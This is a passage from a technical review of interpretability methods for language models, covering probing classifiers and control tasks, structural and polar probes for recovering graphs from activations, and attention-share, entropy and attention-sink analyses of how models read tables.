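Adding a hidden layer, which makes the probe non-linear, raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the memorising task. The non-linear probe's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training), then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably do so.

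Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because words are easier to identify there. The untrained network had come close in accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

The obvious control task for tables assigns each distinct value a random column, so 34 is always labelled column three. This can mislead in two ways. If the test tables contain only new values, no probe can beat chance on the control task, so even a bad probe looks selective. If the values recur, the control task measures how well the probe memorises strings, but memorising them doesn't help with the real task when all columns draw from the same pool of values. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes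 a similar argument about probes for character counts and concludes that control tasks don't suit them.

That conclusion is too strong for tables, because a probe can still memorise positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. One control gives all activations at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for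 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Both controls also apply to tables. To test for memorised positions, researchers can assign position 28 a random column label and keep that label in every table. To test whether the probe uses anything besides position, they can take the values at position 28 in different tables and shuffle their true column labels among them. A probe trained on the true labels that outperforms this second control must be using information other than position.

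High selectivity therefore rules out only the shortcut that the control task tests for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This is too generous for tables, because a probe that relies entirely on position would still show high selectivity against a control task built on the cell values.

### How powerful a probe should be

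The argument for simple probes is that a powerful probe may compute the row or column itself. If the activation at 52 contains some information about every earlier token, a large enough probe could count the pipes among them and output column two, even if the language model had never counted anything. *Grounding Probes* gives this reason for using a linear probe.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy, which is to use the best probe available, however complex. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

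$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy. With three equally common columns, $H(T)$ is 1.58 bits. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.30 bits, the activation carries at least 1.28 bits about the column. If a larger probe lowers the cross-entropy to 0.10 bits, the activation carries at least 1.48 bits. Both bounds are correct, and the second is closer to the true value. Under this definition, learning to predict the label from the activations is how the information is measured, so it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found the information or learned the task.

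They also object to choosing probes by selectivity. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores a label for each word, so the most selective probe is one that is bad at memorising, even though part of knowing a language is having memorised facts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a probe that used a trained prompt instead of a classifier. This probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper's explanation is that activations contain the identity of the word, which is useful for the control task. A high control score may therefore reflect the activations as much as the probe.

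But the mutual-information argument undermines itself, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. If no two texts ever produce the same activation, the activation at 52 determines all the text before it, and therefore the column. We can conclude without a probe that it carries the full 1.58 bits, and the same generally holds for an untrained model. The important question is how easily the information can be extracted. They call for a rigorous measure of this but don't propose one. Their experiments also found only a limited advantage for a model that reads words in context. Multilingual BERT gave more information about parts of speech than context-free word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, where context matters more, its advantage was at most about 12%.

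The probes for numerical scores mentioned earlier show that an activation can contain information that a linear probe can't easily extract. These probes read the activation at the score's own token. If a score is a single token, its embedding already identifies it, yet linear probes did poorly in the early layers. The later layers then can't have added information about the score, but they seem to have made it easier for a linear probe to extract.

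A linear probe is a good starting point for rows and columns because attention heads compute their queries, keys and values as linear functions of the activation, apart from a rescaling. If a linear probe can find the column, a head in the next layer could in principle read it directly. A failure is less conclusive, because the model's feed-forward networks are non-linear and may extract what a linear probe can't. Hewitt and Liang found that non-linear probes did better than linear ones at linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, scoring 92.3% against 89.0%.

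Recent studies tend to report both kinds of probe or add controls. In one comparison from *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 96.1% and a non-linear one 96.9%. In another, the linear probe scored 56.0% and the non-linear one 52.5%, so the larger non-linear probe found nothing that the linear one had missed. Non-linear probes can also be selective. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) ran control tasks with them on BERT and a small Llama model, and accuracy was clearly lower on the control task than on the real task in all five cases.

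Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that takes the effort of learning into account. Imagine that two people have the same activations but only one knows the columns, and has to send them using as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of labels without help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and so on:

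$$L = n_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i=2}^{m} \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B_i$ is block $i$, and $p_{i-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on all earlier blocks. Suppose there are four blocks, each with 30 labels from five tables like the running example. At one layer, the code length per label falls from 1.58 bits in the first block to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the next three, for a total of about 69 bits. At another layer, it falls from 1.58 to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, for a total of about 105. Without the activations, the labels would take 190 bits. Final accuracy could be the same at both layers, but the shorter code shows that the column is easier to learn at the first layer.

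Voita and Titov tested the measure with the two-hidden-layer probe from the table above, whose accuracy is nearly the same on real and random labels. They report that their probes don't need the tuning that selectivity requires. The total code length depends on the amount of data and the size of the blocks, so it is useful mainly for comparing layers or models under identical conditions. A short code also doesn't show whether the model uses the column index.

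### When a result looks wrong

A probe that works on small tables and fails on large ones is especially hard to diagnose. A classifier trained on tables with up to six columns has no class for the eighth, so it gets that column wrong whatever the activations contain. A regression can output 8, but if the columns' representations lie on a curve, a direction that fits the first six may be useless for the rest. The language model itself may also fail to identify columns correctly in large tables. In *MMTU* (2025), models had to retrieve a fact planted in one cell of a large real table, and accuracy quickly fell below 50% beyond about 25 columns. Current frontier models may do better than the 2025 ones, but many probing studies use models smaller than either. Scoring the probe separately on columns one to six of the larger tables, and checking the language model's answers about those tables,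 helps to distinguish these causes.

A low score everywhere can also mean that the label is wrong. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes early probes that made little progress, and concludes that they targeted quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. With tables, a model might represent the number of columns left in the row instead of the number already passed.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
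|---|---|---|
| High score at layer 0 | The values reveal the column, or the tokeniser merges some pipes | Draw all values from one pool; inspect the tokens |
| High score with shuffled labels on unseen tables | Copies of a table on both sides of the split | Split again by whole table |
| High score on a control task | The probe memorises values or positions | Use a linear or smaller probe; vary values and positions |
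| Untrained model does almost as well | The architecture and the text supply the information | Compare selectivity or description length |
| High R² but wrong cells | The table is wide, so the error exceeds half a column | Convert R² into columns; train a classifier |
| High row score, little better than position | Lower rows come later in the text | Add more text of random length before the table |
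| Collapse on larger tables | Missing classes, a curved representation, or a model that has lost track | Score the familiar columns separately; check the model's answers |
| Low score at every layer | Wrong label, wrong token or too few tables | Try columns remaining, the pipes, or more training tables |

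## Recovering a graph from a model's activations

Unlike a column number, which belongs to one token, an edge involves two, so a probe for edges has to take the activations of two nodes and predict whether and how they are connected. An ordinary classifier could do this one pair at a time, but its predictions might be inconsistent. For example, it might predict that A is one step from B, B is one step from C, and A is five steps from C. The probes in this section avoid most of these inconsistencies by assigning each node a single point in space and inferring the graph from the points' positions.

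### The structural probe

The idea comes from the study of grammar, where linguists draw a sentence as a tree whose nodes are words and whose edges join, for example, a verb to its subject. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The word "store" comes right before "was", but in the tree it is four edges away, while "chef" is one edge away. Anyone who knows the shortest-path distance between every pair of words can redraw the tree by joining those at distance one.

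Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the activations of ELMo and BERT. Activations contain much besides grammar, so the raw distance between two of them may have little to do with the tree. Their probe first multiplies every activation by a matrix $B$, which turns it into a point with $k$ coordinates. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between their points:

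$$\hat{d}(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training looks for the $B$ that brings these predictions closest to the true distances $d(i,j)$:

$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d(i,j) - \hat{d}(i,j) \right|$$

Here $s$ runs over the training sentences, and dividing by the squared number of words keeps long sentences from dominating. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

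It may seem odd to match a number of edges with a squared distance. Hewitt and Manning did so because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason. Place the path a-b-c-d at these points:

```
a (0, 0, 0)    b (1, 0, 0)    c (1, 1, 0)    d (1, 1, 1)
```

Each edge is a step of length one at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is 1 from a to b, 2 from a to c and 3 from a to d, which matches the number of edges between them. This works for any tree, given enough dimensions. Plain distance would also work for the path, with the four nodes evenly spaced along a straight line, but it fails as soon as a tree branches. If a central node has three neighbours, any two of them are two steps apart and each is one step from the centre, so the centre would have to be exactly halfway between them. This can't be true of all three pairs, because only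 one point can be directly opposite each neighbour at that distance.

To turn predicted distances into a tree, one joins the closest pair of nodes, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that would close a loop. The result is the minimum spanning tree, whose edges have no direction because the distance from a to b is the same as from b to a. Hewitt and Manning trained another map whose squared vector lengths track how deep each word is in the tree, which gives each edge a direction. They found suitable maps for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines.

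### Reading a rank correlation

Many studies score predicted distances with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ). They rank all pairs of nodes by true distance and again by predicted distance, then compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied pairs share their average rank. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The measure suits graphs because only the order of the distances matters, not their scale.

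Suppose a probe makes these predictions for the path a-b-c-d:

| Pair | True distance | Predicted distance | True rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| bc | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| cd | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| ac | 2 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| bd | 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| ad | 3 | 3.0 | 6 | 6 |

Even with a rank correlation of about 0.77, the recovered graph is wrong. A path of four nodes has three edges, but taking the three closest pairs (ab, bc and ac) as the edges gives a triangle and leaves d unconnected. The edge ac is false, and the real edge cd is missing.

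Suppose another probe predicts 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for the three real edges, then 2.0 for ad, 2.1 for ac and 2.2 for bd. It finds every edge, but its rank correlation is only 0.74 because it places ad, the most distant pair, closer together than ac and bd. This is lower than the score of the previous probe, which gets the graph wrong.

The score also has a practical ceiling below 1, because a probe can reach 1 only by predicting exactly equal values for tied pairs. A probe that sorted all six pairs correctly, but with small differences between predictions that should be equal, would get 0.93. A reported 0.80 is therefore closer to the best realistic result than it looks, but it gives little indication of how many edges are right.

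The result also depends on how we pick edges. If we know in advance that the graph is a tree, we can apply the spanning-tree method to the predictions in the table. It adds ab and bc, skips ac because that edge would close a loop, and then adds cd, which recovers the whole path. This corrects the error using the researcher's knowledge that the graph has no loops, which didn't come from the activations. We can't make the same correction for graphs that may contain loops.

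Real probes show the same disagreement between scores. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained two probes of identical form on a multilingual version of BERT. One was the structural probe. The other learned to make the correct tree the minimum spanning tree, which only requires placing words "near" or "far". The tree-trained probe found a larger share of edges in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English, but the structural probe had the higher rank correlation in all nine. When the researchers recomputed the distances from each probe's predicted tree, the average gap in rank correlation shrank to 0.0006.

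Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer the share of edges recovered, since it is well understood and nobody has explained why rank correlation should matter more. Their preference seems right for claims about a graph's edges. A study that reports only a rank correlation has shown that nearby nodes tend to have nearby activations, which is weaker than recovering the graph.

### Direction as the type of relation

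The structural probe treats all edges alike, so it can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the direction from one point to another encodes the type of relation, while distance still encodes whether a relation exists. In the paper's polar probe, all subject relations should point in one direction and all object relations in another, at right angles to the first, and reversing a relation reverses its direction.

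They tested this on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large. One score was the probability that two relations of the same type point in more similar directions than two of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and a polar probe on an untrained model 50%, which is chance. The raw activations scored 80% without any probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is probably because words of the same part of speech lie close together, so the arrow from a noun to a verb has a typical direction in any sentence. A probe may therefore get the type right from the words alone, even if the model hasn't connected them.

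Grammar is also something that a model meets throughout its training. A graph in a prompt may be entirely new. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, therefore applied the polar probe to small graphs described in text. Their training objective has two terms. The structural term rewards the correct order of distances:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = 1 - \rho(\hat{D}, D)$$

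$D$ holds the shortest-path distances between all nodes, and $\hat{D}$ holds the distances between their points. Ranks change in jumps, which training can't follow, so the study uses a smooth approximation of ρ. It also uses plain distances, since squaring them wouldn't change their order. (The 2024 probe instead minimised the absolute error, as the structural probe does.)

The angular term concerns only the set $E$ of directly related pairs:

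$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{|E|\,|T|} \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \sum_{r \in T} \left( \cos(\delta_{ij}, p_r) - m_{ijr} \right)^2$$

Here $T$ is the set of relation types, $\delta_{ij}$ is the arrow between the points of $i$ and $j$, and $p_r$ is the prototype direction the probe learns for type $r$. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and -1 for opposite arrows. The target $m_{ijr}$ is 1 if relation $r$ holds from $i$ to $j$, -1 if it holds from $j$ to $i$, and 0 otherwise. Both terms are averages over graphs, and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_s + \lambda \mathcal{L}_a$ with $\lambda = 5$.

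Suppose the ball is left of the plane. The arrow between them has a cosine of 0.8 with the prototype for "left of" and 0.3 with the prototype for "below". The targets are 1 and 0, so the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.065. If the plane were left of the ball instead, the first target would be -1, and the same arrow would have a squared error of 3.24 for "left of".

### Graphs described in text

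The study covers five domains: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who follow or help one another, family trees and metro maps. The text states every direct relation, whereas in some other experiments the model has to infer the graph from random walks. Relations come in random order, and each can appear in either direction ("James is the dad of Joseph" or "Joseph is the son of James"). The probe uses activations from a list of all the names at the end of the text, so it can't infer a relation from how close two names are in the description.

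For each domain, the probe learned from 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each and was tested on 50 other graphs with 30 descriptions each. Thirty graphs are very few for a probe with about 2.1 million weights, which map the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3 8B activation to 512 coordinates. The result is credible because of the test on unseen graphs and the comparison with the untrained model.

In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation peaked at about 0.80 for the existence of relations and at about 0.50 to 0.70 for their type, both around layers 12 to 15 of 32. In the same model with random weights, both correlations stayed near zero at every layer. Scores also rose during training in OLMo-7B, a model with public checkpoints, and with model size in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. About 32 coordinates were enough for most of the performance.

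The type scores are much lower than the existence scores, partly because of how the study computes them. It compares cosines with targets for all pairs of variables, including those that the text doesn't relate directly. Suppose a model places four variables in perfect order along a line. The arrow between two neighbours matches the prototype for "greater than", but so does the arrow between variables two places apart, whose target is 0 because only neighbours count as related. This arrangement gets a rank correlation of 0.71. With $n$ variables it gets $\sqrt{2/n}$, so a type score near 0.7 may be about as high as the geometry allows.

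Both scores fell as graphs gained entities. For social interactions and metro maps, the type score dropped by more than half when the graphs had two more entities. The ceiling explains only a little of this, at least in the simple case of the line, where a perfect score falls from 0.71 to 0.58 as the number of variables rises from four to six. Real tables and graphs are often far larger, and the study gives little reason to expect the code to persist in them.

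The probe's scores also depend on the names used in the graphs. All training graphs drew on the same 13 names per domain, so the probe could have memorised where, say, "plane" tends to lie. When Diego-Simón and colleagues tested it with 13 new names, scores fell substantially but stayed well above chance. Rewording the relations ("rightward of" instead of "to the right of") lowered scores much less, as did removing the instructions, which had told the model to work out, for example, the grid coordinates of every object. The model therefore seems to build much of this geometry without being told to.

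The family tree results need more caution. Type scores were already fairly high in the early layers, probably because names indicate each person's gender, and therefore whether a parent is a mother or a father. When learned prototypes were applied to the raw activations without a trained map, type scores were high for family trees and grid layouts but near chance for the other three domains. Existence scores in this setup were close to chance in all five domains, so the trained map is needed to recover distance.

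To test whether the geometry is related to the model's answers, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B about one relation in each of 500 graphs, such as which variable is immediately greater than y. When the probe's errors about types were larger, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. The probe recovers existence best, but its errors about existence showed no such link.

They also changed the activations by converting a prototype back into a vector with the same dimension as the model's activations, then adding it to the correct entity's activation or subtracting it. In the middle layers, adding the vector reliably raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered the probability. This is evidence that the vector's direction affects the answer, but the test only compares adding with subtracting and doesn't include a random vector of the same length as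 a control. It also doesn't show that the model moves to the answer a changed graph would imply, which in a grid might mean naming the object on the right instead of the one on the left.

### Why some graphs don't fit a flat space

A perfect polar code gives each type of relation a fixed arrow, but for some graphs, such as family trees, no arrangement of points allows this. If the step from a child to its mother is the arrow $m$ and the step to its father is $f$, then your father's mother is at $f + m$ from you and your mother's father is at $m + f$. These sums are equal, so two different people occupy the same point.

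Siblings are also a problem. The same arrow leads from a mother to each of her sons, so two brothers would also coincide. If Emily and Anna are sisters, "sister of" holds in both directions, so the arrow from Emily to Anna would have to equal its own reverse. For this reason, Diego-Simón and colleagues gave siblings no direction and included them only in the structural term.

With metro maps, the main problem is that distance in space doesn't match distance by train. Suppose two lines cross at right angles, as the angular term favours. A stop three stations from the crossing on one line and a stop three stations from it on the other are six stations apart by train, but only $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2, units apart in space. Two stops five stations apart on one line are 5 units apart, so even the order of the distances is wrong. A circular line can't be represented at all, because steps in one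 fixed direction never lead back to the start.

Objects on a grid have a mild form of the same problem, although the study classes them as fitting a flat space. The study measures the distance between two objects by counting the relations that separate them, not by the straight line between them. With up to four objects, counting never reverses the straight-line order of two distances, but with five it can.

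A low score on a metro map may therefore reflect a limitation of the probe, because the model could represent the map well in a curved or other form that no flat arrangement captures. Conversely, a polar code can work among close neighbours even where the whole graph doesn't fit a flat arrangement.

### The graph of an argument

Arguments have a graph structure too, with statements as nodes and an edge from each premise to the conclusion it supports. In *From Chains to DAGs*, Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) looked for such graphs in the activations of Qwen3 and several other models. Most of their examples come from ProofWriter, a dataset of facts and rules with worked proofs. In one example, Fiona is cold. Under the rules, cold people are green, green people are young, people who are both green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. It follows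 that Fiona is nice.

The model's input is the facts and rules followed by a single statement from the proof, and the probes use the average activation over that statement's tokens. One probe predicts a statement's depth, meaning how far along the argument it comes, and another predicts the distance between two statements. Both depth and distance count steps along the longest chain. For example, "Fiona is green" directly supports "Fiona is nice", but the longest chain between them has four steps, so their distance is four. Because directly linked statements can be more than one step apart by this measure, a separate probe predicts whether two statements are directly linked.

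In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best in the middle layers. Zhong and colleagues compared them with versions that had only the statement without the facts and rules, only the statement's word counts, or shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, performance fell to about chance. On ProofWriter, word counts did little better, and the statement alone gave a weak signal that hardly grew from layer to layer. Both text-only versions did slightly better on grade-school maths problems, presumably because the wording reveals more.

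The probe still does clearly better when the model has read the facts and rules, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model has worked out the argument. A model that merely recognises repeated sentences could separate premises from conclusions, because the premise "Fiona is cold" appears word for word in the facts and the conclusion "Fiona is nice" does not. None of the baselines tests for this, because they all remove the facts or break the labels. Repetition wouldn't explain how a probe orders the intermediate conclusions, though, since none of them appear in the facts.

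Accurate edge recovery can also come from depth alone. In the test set, 90% of pairs one level apart are directly linked, compared with 8% to 11% of pairs two to five levels apart. A rule that uses only the true depths and links every pair one level apart would find 82% of the edges between statements up to five levels apart, and 90% of its links would be correct. A reconstructed graph is therefore weak evidence about individual edges unless it beats this rule. The researchers' reconstructions found many of the true edges but also added false ones, with recall above precision in every layer.

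They then changed the activations while Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, nudging them towards the correct graph. They ran the model three times on each of 121 problems it had originally got wrong. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 runs ended in a correct answer. With one nudge 63 did, and with three nudges 73. On 121 problems the model had originally got right, the number of correct runs was 332 without a nudge and between 331 and 336 with nudges. Choosing the nudge requires the correct graph, so the method can't be applied to a new problem whose proof is unknown. The comparison also doesn't include random nudges of the same size, which might correct some failed runs too.

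## Measuring attention over a table

A probe can show that the activation at 52 contains a column number, but not which tokens that information came from. Attention weights give part of that missing information. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token it generates. Studies summarize these with a few measures.

### Share, entropy and contribution

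*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* divides each prompt into the system prompt (general instructions and the tokens that open the conversation), the table and the question. At a given layer, the share of attention that goes to a segment $S$ is

$$D(S) = \frac{1}{|G|\,M} \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}^m}{\sum_{k \in P} \alpha_{ik}^m}$$

where $\alpha_{ij}^m$ is the weight that head $m$ gives to token $j$ from token $i$, $M$ is the number of heads, $G$ is the set of generated tokens and $P$ is the set of prompt tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.40 on the system prompt, 0.24 on the table, 0.16 on the question and 0.20 on the part of the answer already written. The table's share is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30, because the denominator leaves out the answer.

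The share doesn't indicate whether the attention within the table is focused or spread out. Entropy measures this:

$$E = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the fraction of the table's attention that falls on cell $j$. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 16 cells, each $p_j$ is 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits. If half the attention falls on one cell and the other 15 share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 30, or about 2.95 bits, the same as for attention spread evenly over about 7.7 cells.

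Entropy is the same whether the favoured cell is the right one or a wrong one. The study computes it over tokens instead of cells, so if each of the 16 cells had two tokens, attention spread evenly over them would give 5 bits instead of 4. And because it adds up the heads before computing the entropy, 16 heads that each attend to a different cell alone would also give 4 bits, although each head is perfectly focused.

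Neither measure takes account of what a head copies from the tokens it attends to. A token with a short value vector contributes little even at a high weight. The value-weighted contribution of a segment corrects for this:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|G|\,M} \sum_{i \in G} \left\lVert \sum_{j \in S} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_{ij}^m\, h_j W^m \right\rVert$$

The matrix $W^m$ turns the activation $h_j$ into the vector that head $m$ would add to the residual stream if it gave token $j$ all its attention weight. Suppose a head gives 0.8 to the first token of the prompt, whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to the token 52, whose vector has length 3. The contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.6, so the token 52 contributes 7.5 times as much with a quarter of the weight.

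### The attention sink

Many heads behave much like this lopsided example. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to copy. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the leftover weight collects on a token with little content, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token, the only one that every later token can attend to, but it can also be a delimiter.

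The mechanism starts with a few very large values in the sink's activation. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured a maximum of 17,536 at the first token in one ordinary model, but only 378 in a version with gated attention, which lets the model scale down a head's output directly. The model rescales its activations before each attention step. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that this rescaling turns different sink activations into nearly the same vector, so their keys hardly depend on the text. In some heads, the sink's key is much closer to the queries than other keys are, so the sink gets a high score.

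Its effect on the output is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out in a study of diffusion language models, a head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of its value vectors' lengths:

$$\lVert o_i \rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$$

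A head that puts most of its weight on value vectors with small norms therefore leaves the activation almost unchanged. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink adds nearly the same thing to every token that attends to it, so its contribution works like a constant.

A table's raw share of attention can change even when the model handles the cells in the same way. Suppose the attention sink takes 0.60 of a head's weight, the table 0.30 and the question 0.10. If the sink's weight falls to 0.20 and the others grow in proportion, the table's share doubles to 0.60, even though the table still gets three times as much weight as the question. *A Closer Look* reports that fine-tuning on tables, as in TableGPT2, raises attention to the table and weakens the sink. Some of that increase may be due only to the weaker sink.

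A sink could also lie inside the table, since tables contain many delimiters. If much of the attention on the table fell on a single pipe, the entropy would be low, just as it would be if that attention fell on the right cell. Measuring entropy over only the cell values would avoid this.

### Three phases in sixteen models

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* applied these measures to 16 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Eight are general models, five were trained further on tables, and three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. The 2,000 test items come equally from four datasets, three of questions (WTQ, HiTab and AIT-QA, the last two with nested headers) and one of claims (TabFact).

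The study describes three phases. In the early layers, attention covers the whole table. In the middle layers, it narrows to the cells that matter for the question, and its entropy reaches its minimum. In the late layers, attention spreads out a little again, while the table's value-weighted contribution rises and peaks near the end. The table's share of attention is modest throughout. It is highest in the first layers, falls, and peaks again around layers 10 to 15 in the two models that the study examines most closely, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The system prompt has a high share in most layers but a low contribution, as expected if it contains the sink.

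In larger models, the second peak comes in a deeper layer and the entropy stays low over more layers. The mixture models narrow their attention more gradually. Their attention covers some of the cells, then the whole table, then the cells relevant to the answer.

One example uses a medal table from the Asian Winter Games and the question "which nation won the most gold medals?" At layer 14, Llama 3.1 8B attends mainly to "China" and to the header "Gold". The model could be looking up the answer, or it could be attending to the top of the table, since China is in the first row of data. Moving China's row to the bottom would distinguish these explanations.

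The averages include only attention from the tokens that the model generates, so they also cover less of the process than the three phases suggest. They leave out attention within the table, such as from 52 to "age". They also leave out attention from the question to the table, where the model can already collect information because the question comes after the table in these prompts. For the three sets of questions, the model is told to answer in JSON, so many of the generated tokens are brackets, quotation marks and the word "answer", although a cell may matter only for the few tokens that spell out the answer.

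The pattern isn't enough for a correct answer, because it also appears in models that rarely give one. Llama 3.2 1B scored between 5.4% and 9.8% on the four benchmarks, and the mixture model OLMoE scored between 2.2% and 14.6%. Guessing would score about 50% on TabFact, so these models probably failed to follow the answer format. They may still have found the right cells, but their attention doesn't show whether they did.

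### Formats and written reasoning

HTML tables received a slightly larger share of attention than Markdown tables and had clearly higher entropy. The researchers suggest that HTML's tags spread attention over more tokens, which makes it harder for a model to focus on particular cells. But more tokens alone raise this entropy. If a table takes twice as many tokens in HTML and attention is spread just as evenly, the entropy rises by one bit. Summing the attention weights within each cell before computing the entropy would show whether the focus on cells changes.

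Accuracy barely differed between Markdown and HTML when models answered directly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.0% with Markdown and 58.0% with HTML, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.2% and 61.4%. The researchers also plotted activations in two dimensions and found that those for the two formats were closer together in deeper layers. This fits the small gaps in accuracy, but such plots can distort distances. When Llama wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought), it scored 62.4% with Markdown and 58.4% with HTML.

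Chain-of-thought raised accuracy in all five models tested. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 67.2% for Qwen2.5 7B with Markdown, and from 69.8% to 82.3% for Table-R1-7B, a Qwen model trained on tables by reinforcement learning. The study marks all ten gains as statistically significant, even though Llama's accuracy with HTML rose only from 58.0% to 58.4% and the intervals of ±2.1 points overlap almost completely. Chain-of-thought also raised the table's share of attention, especially in the middle and late layers.

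A chain of reasoning mentions the table more often than a short answer does, so the researchers repeated the measurement for the tokens of the final answer alone. The increase remained only in the early layers, at 1.85% in layer 1 of Llama and between 1.52% and 13.56% in layers 1 to 4 of Qwen. In the middle and late layers, the table's share was slightly lower than with direct answers, although the researchers write in their summary of this finding that the effect persists.

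Their explanation is that the written reasoning already contains what the model needs from the table, so later layers attend to the reasoning instead. This is plausible, but the table's share of attention can't show it directly because it is calculated over prompt tokens only. If a head moved half its weight from the prompt to the reasoning, taking the same proportion from every segment, the table's share would not change.

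### Depth and experts

The study also asks how many layers a model needs before its prediction settles. It uses the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it were the last and converts it into probabilities for the next token. The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's final ones, for the tables and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. These are the layers at which the two distributions came close:

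| Model | Total layers | Tables | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 32 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 44 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 26 | 29 |
| TAMA | 32 | 26 | 23 |
| Table-R1-7B | 28 | 25 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 43 | 43 |

The table task settled at a later layer than maths in five of the seven models, though by only one layer in two of those five. In Llama 3.1 8B, it settled earlier than maths. In TAMA, a Llama model with extra training on tables, the table task settled at the same layer as in Llama 3.1 8B, but maths settled six layers earlier, which reversed the order of the two tasks.

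The tasks differed little on another measure, the first layer at which at least two of the five most likely tokens match the final five (an overlap above 0.3). That layer came between 67% and 94% of the way through the network in all 16 models. The claim that tables need deeper processing than maths therefore depends on the choice of measure, and on one maths dataset.

In the three mixture models, the researchers counted how often table tokens activated each expert (a feed-forward network in such a model). The choice of experts was most concentrated in the middle layers, where the experts overlapped little with those active on maths problems. The two tasks shared more experts in the early and late layers. The researchers call the middle-layer experts table-specific, but these experts may be responding to the pipes, short entries and numbers common in table text. If so, they would be just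 as active in a table with its cells shuffled at random. The researchers also did not switch any experts off to see whether the answers got worse.

### Whether the models depend on the pattern

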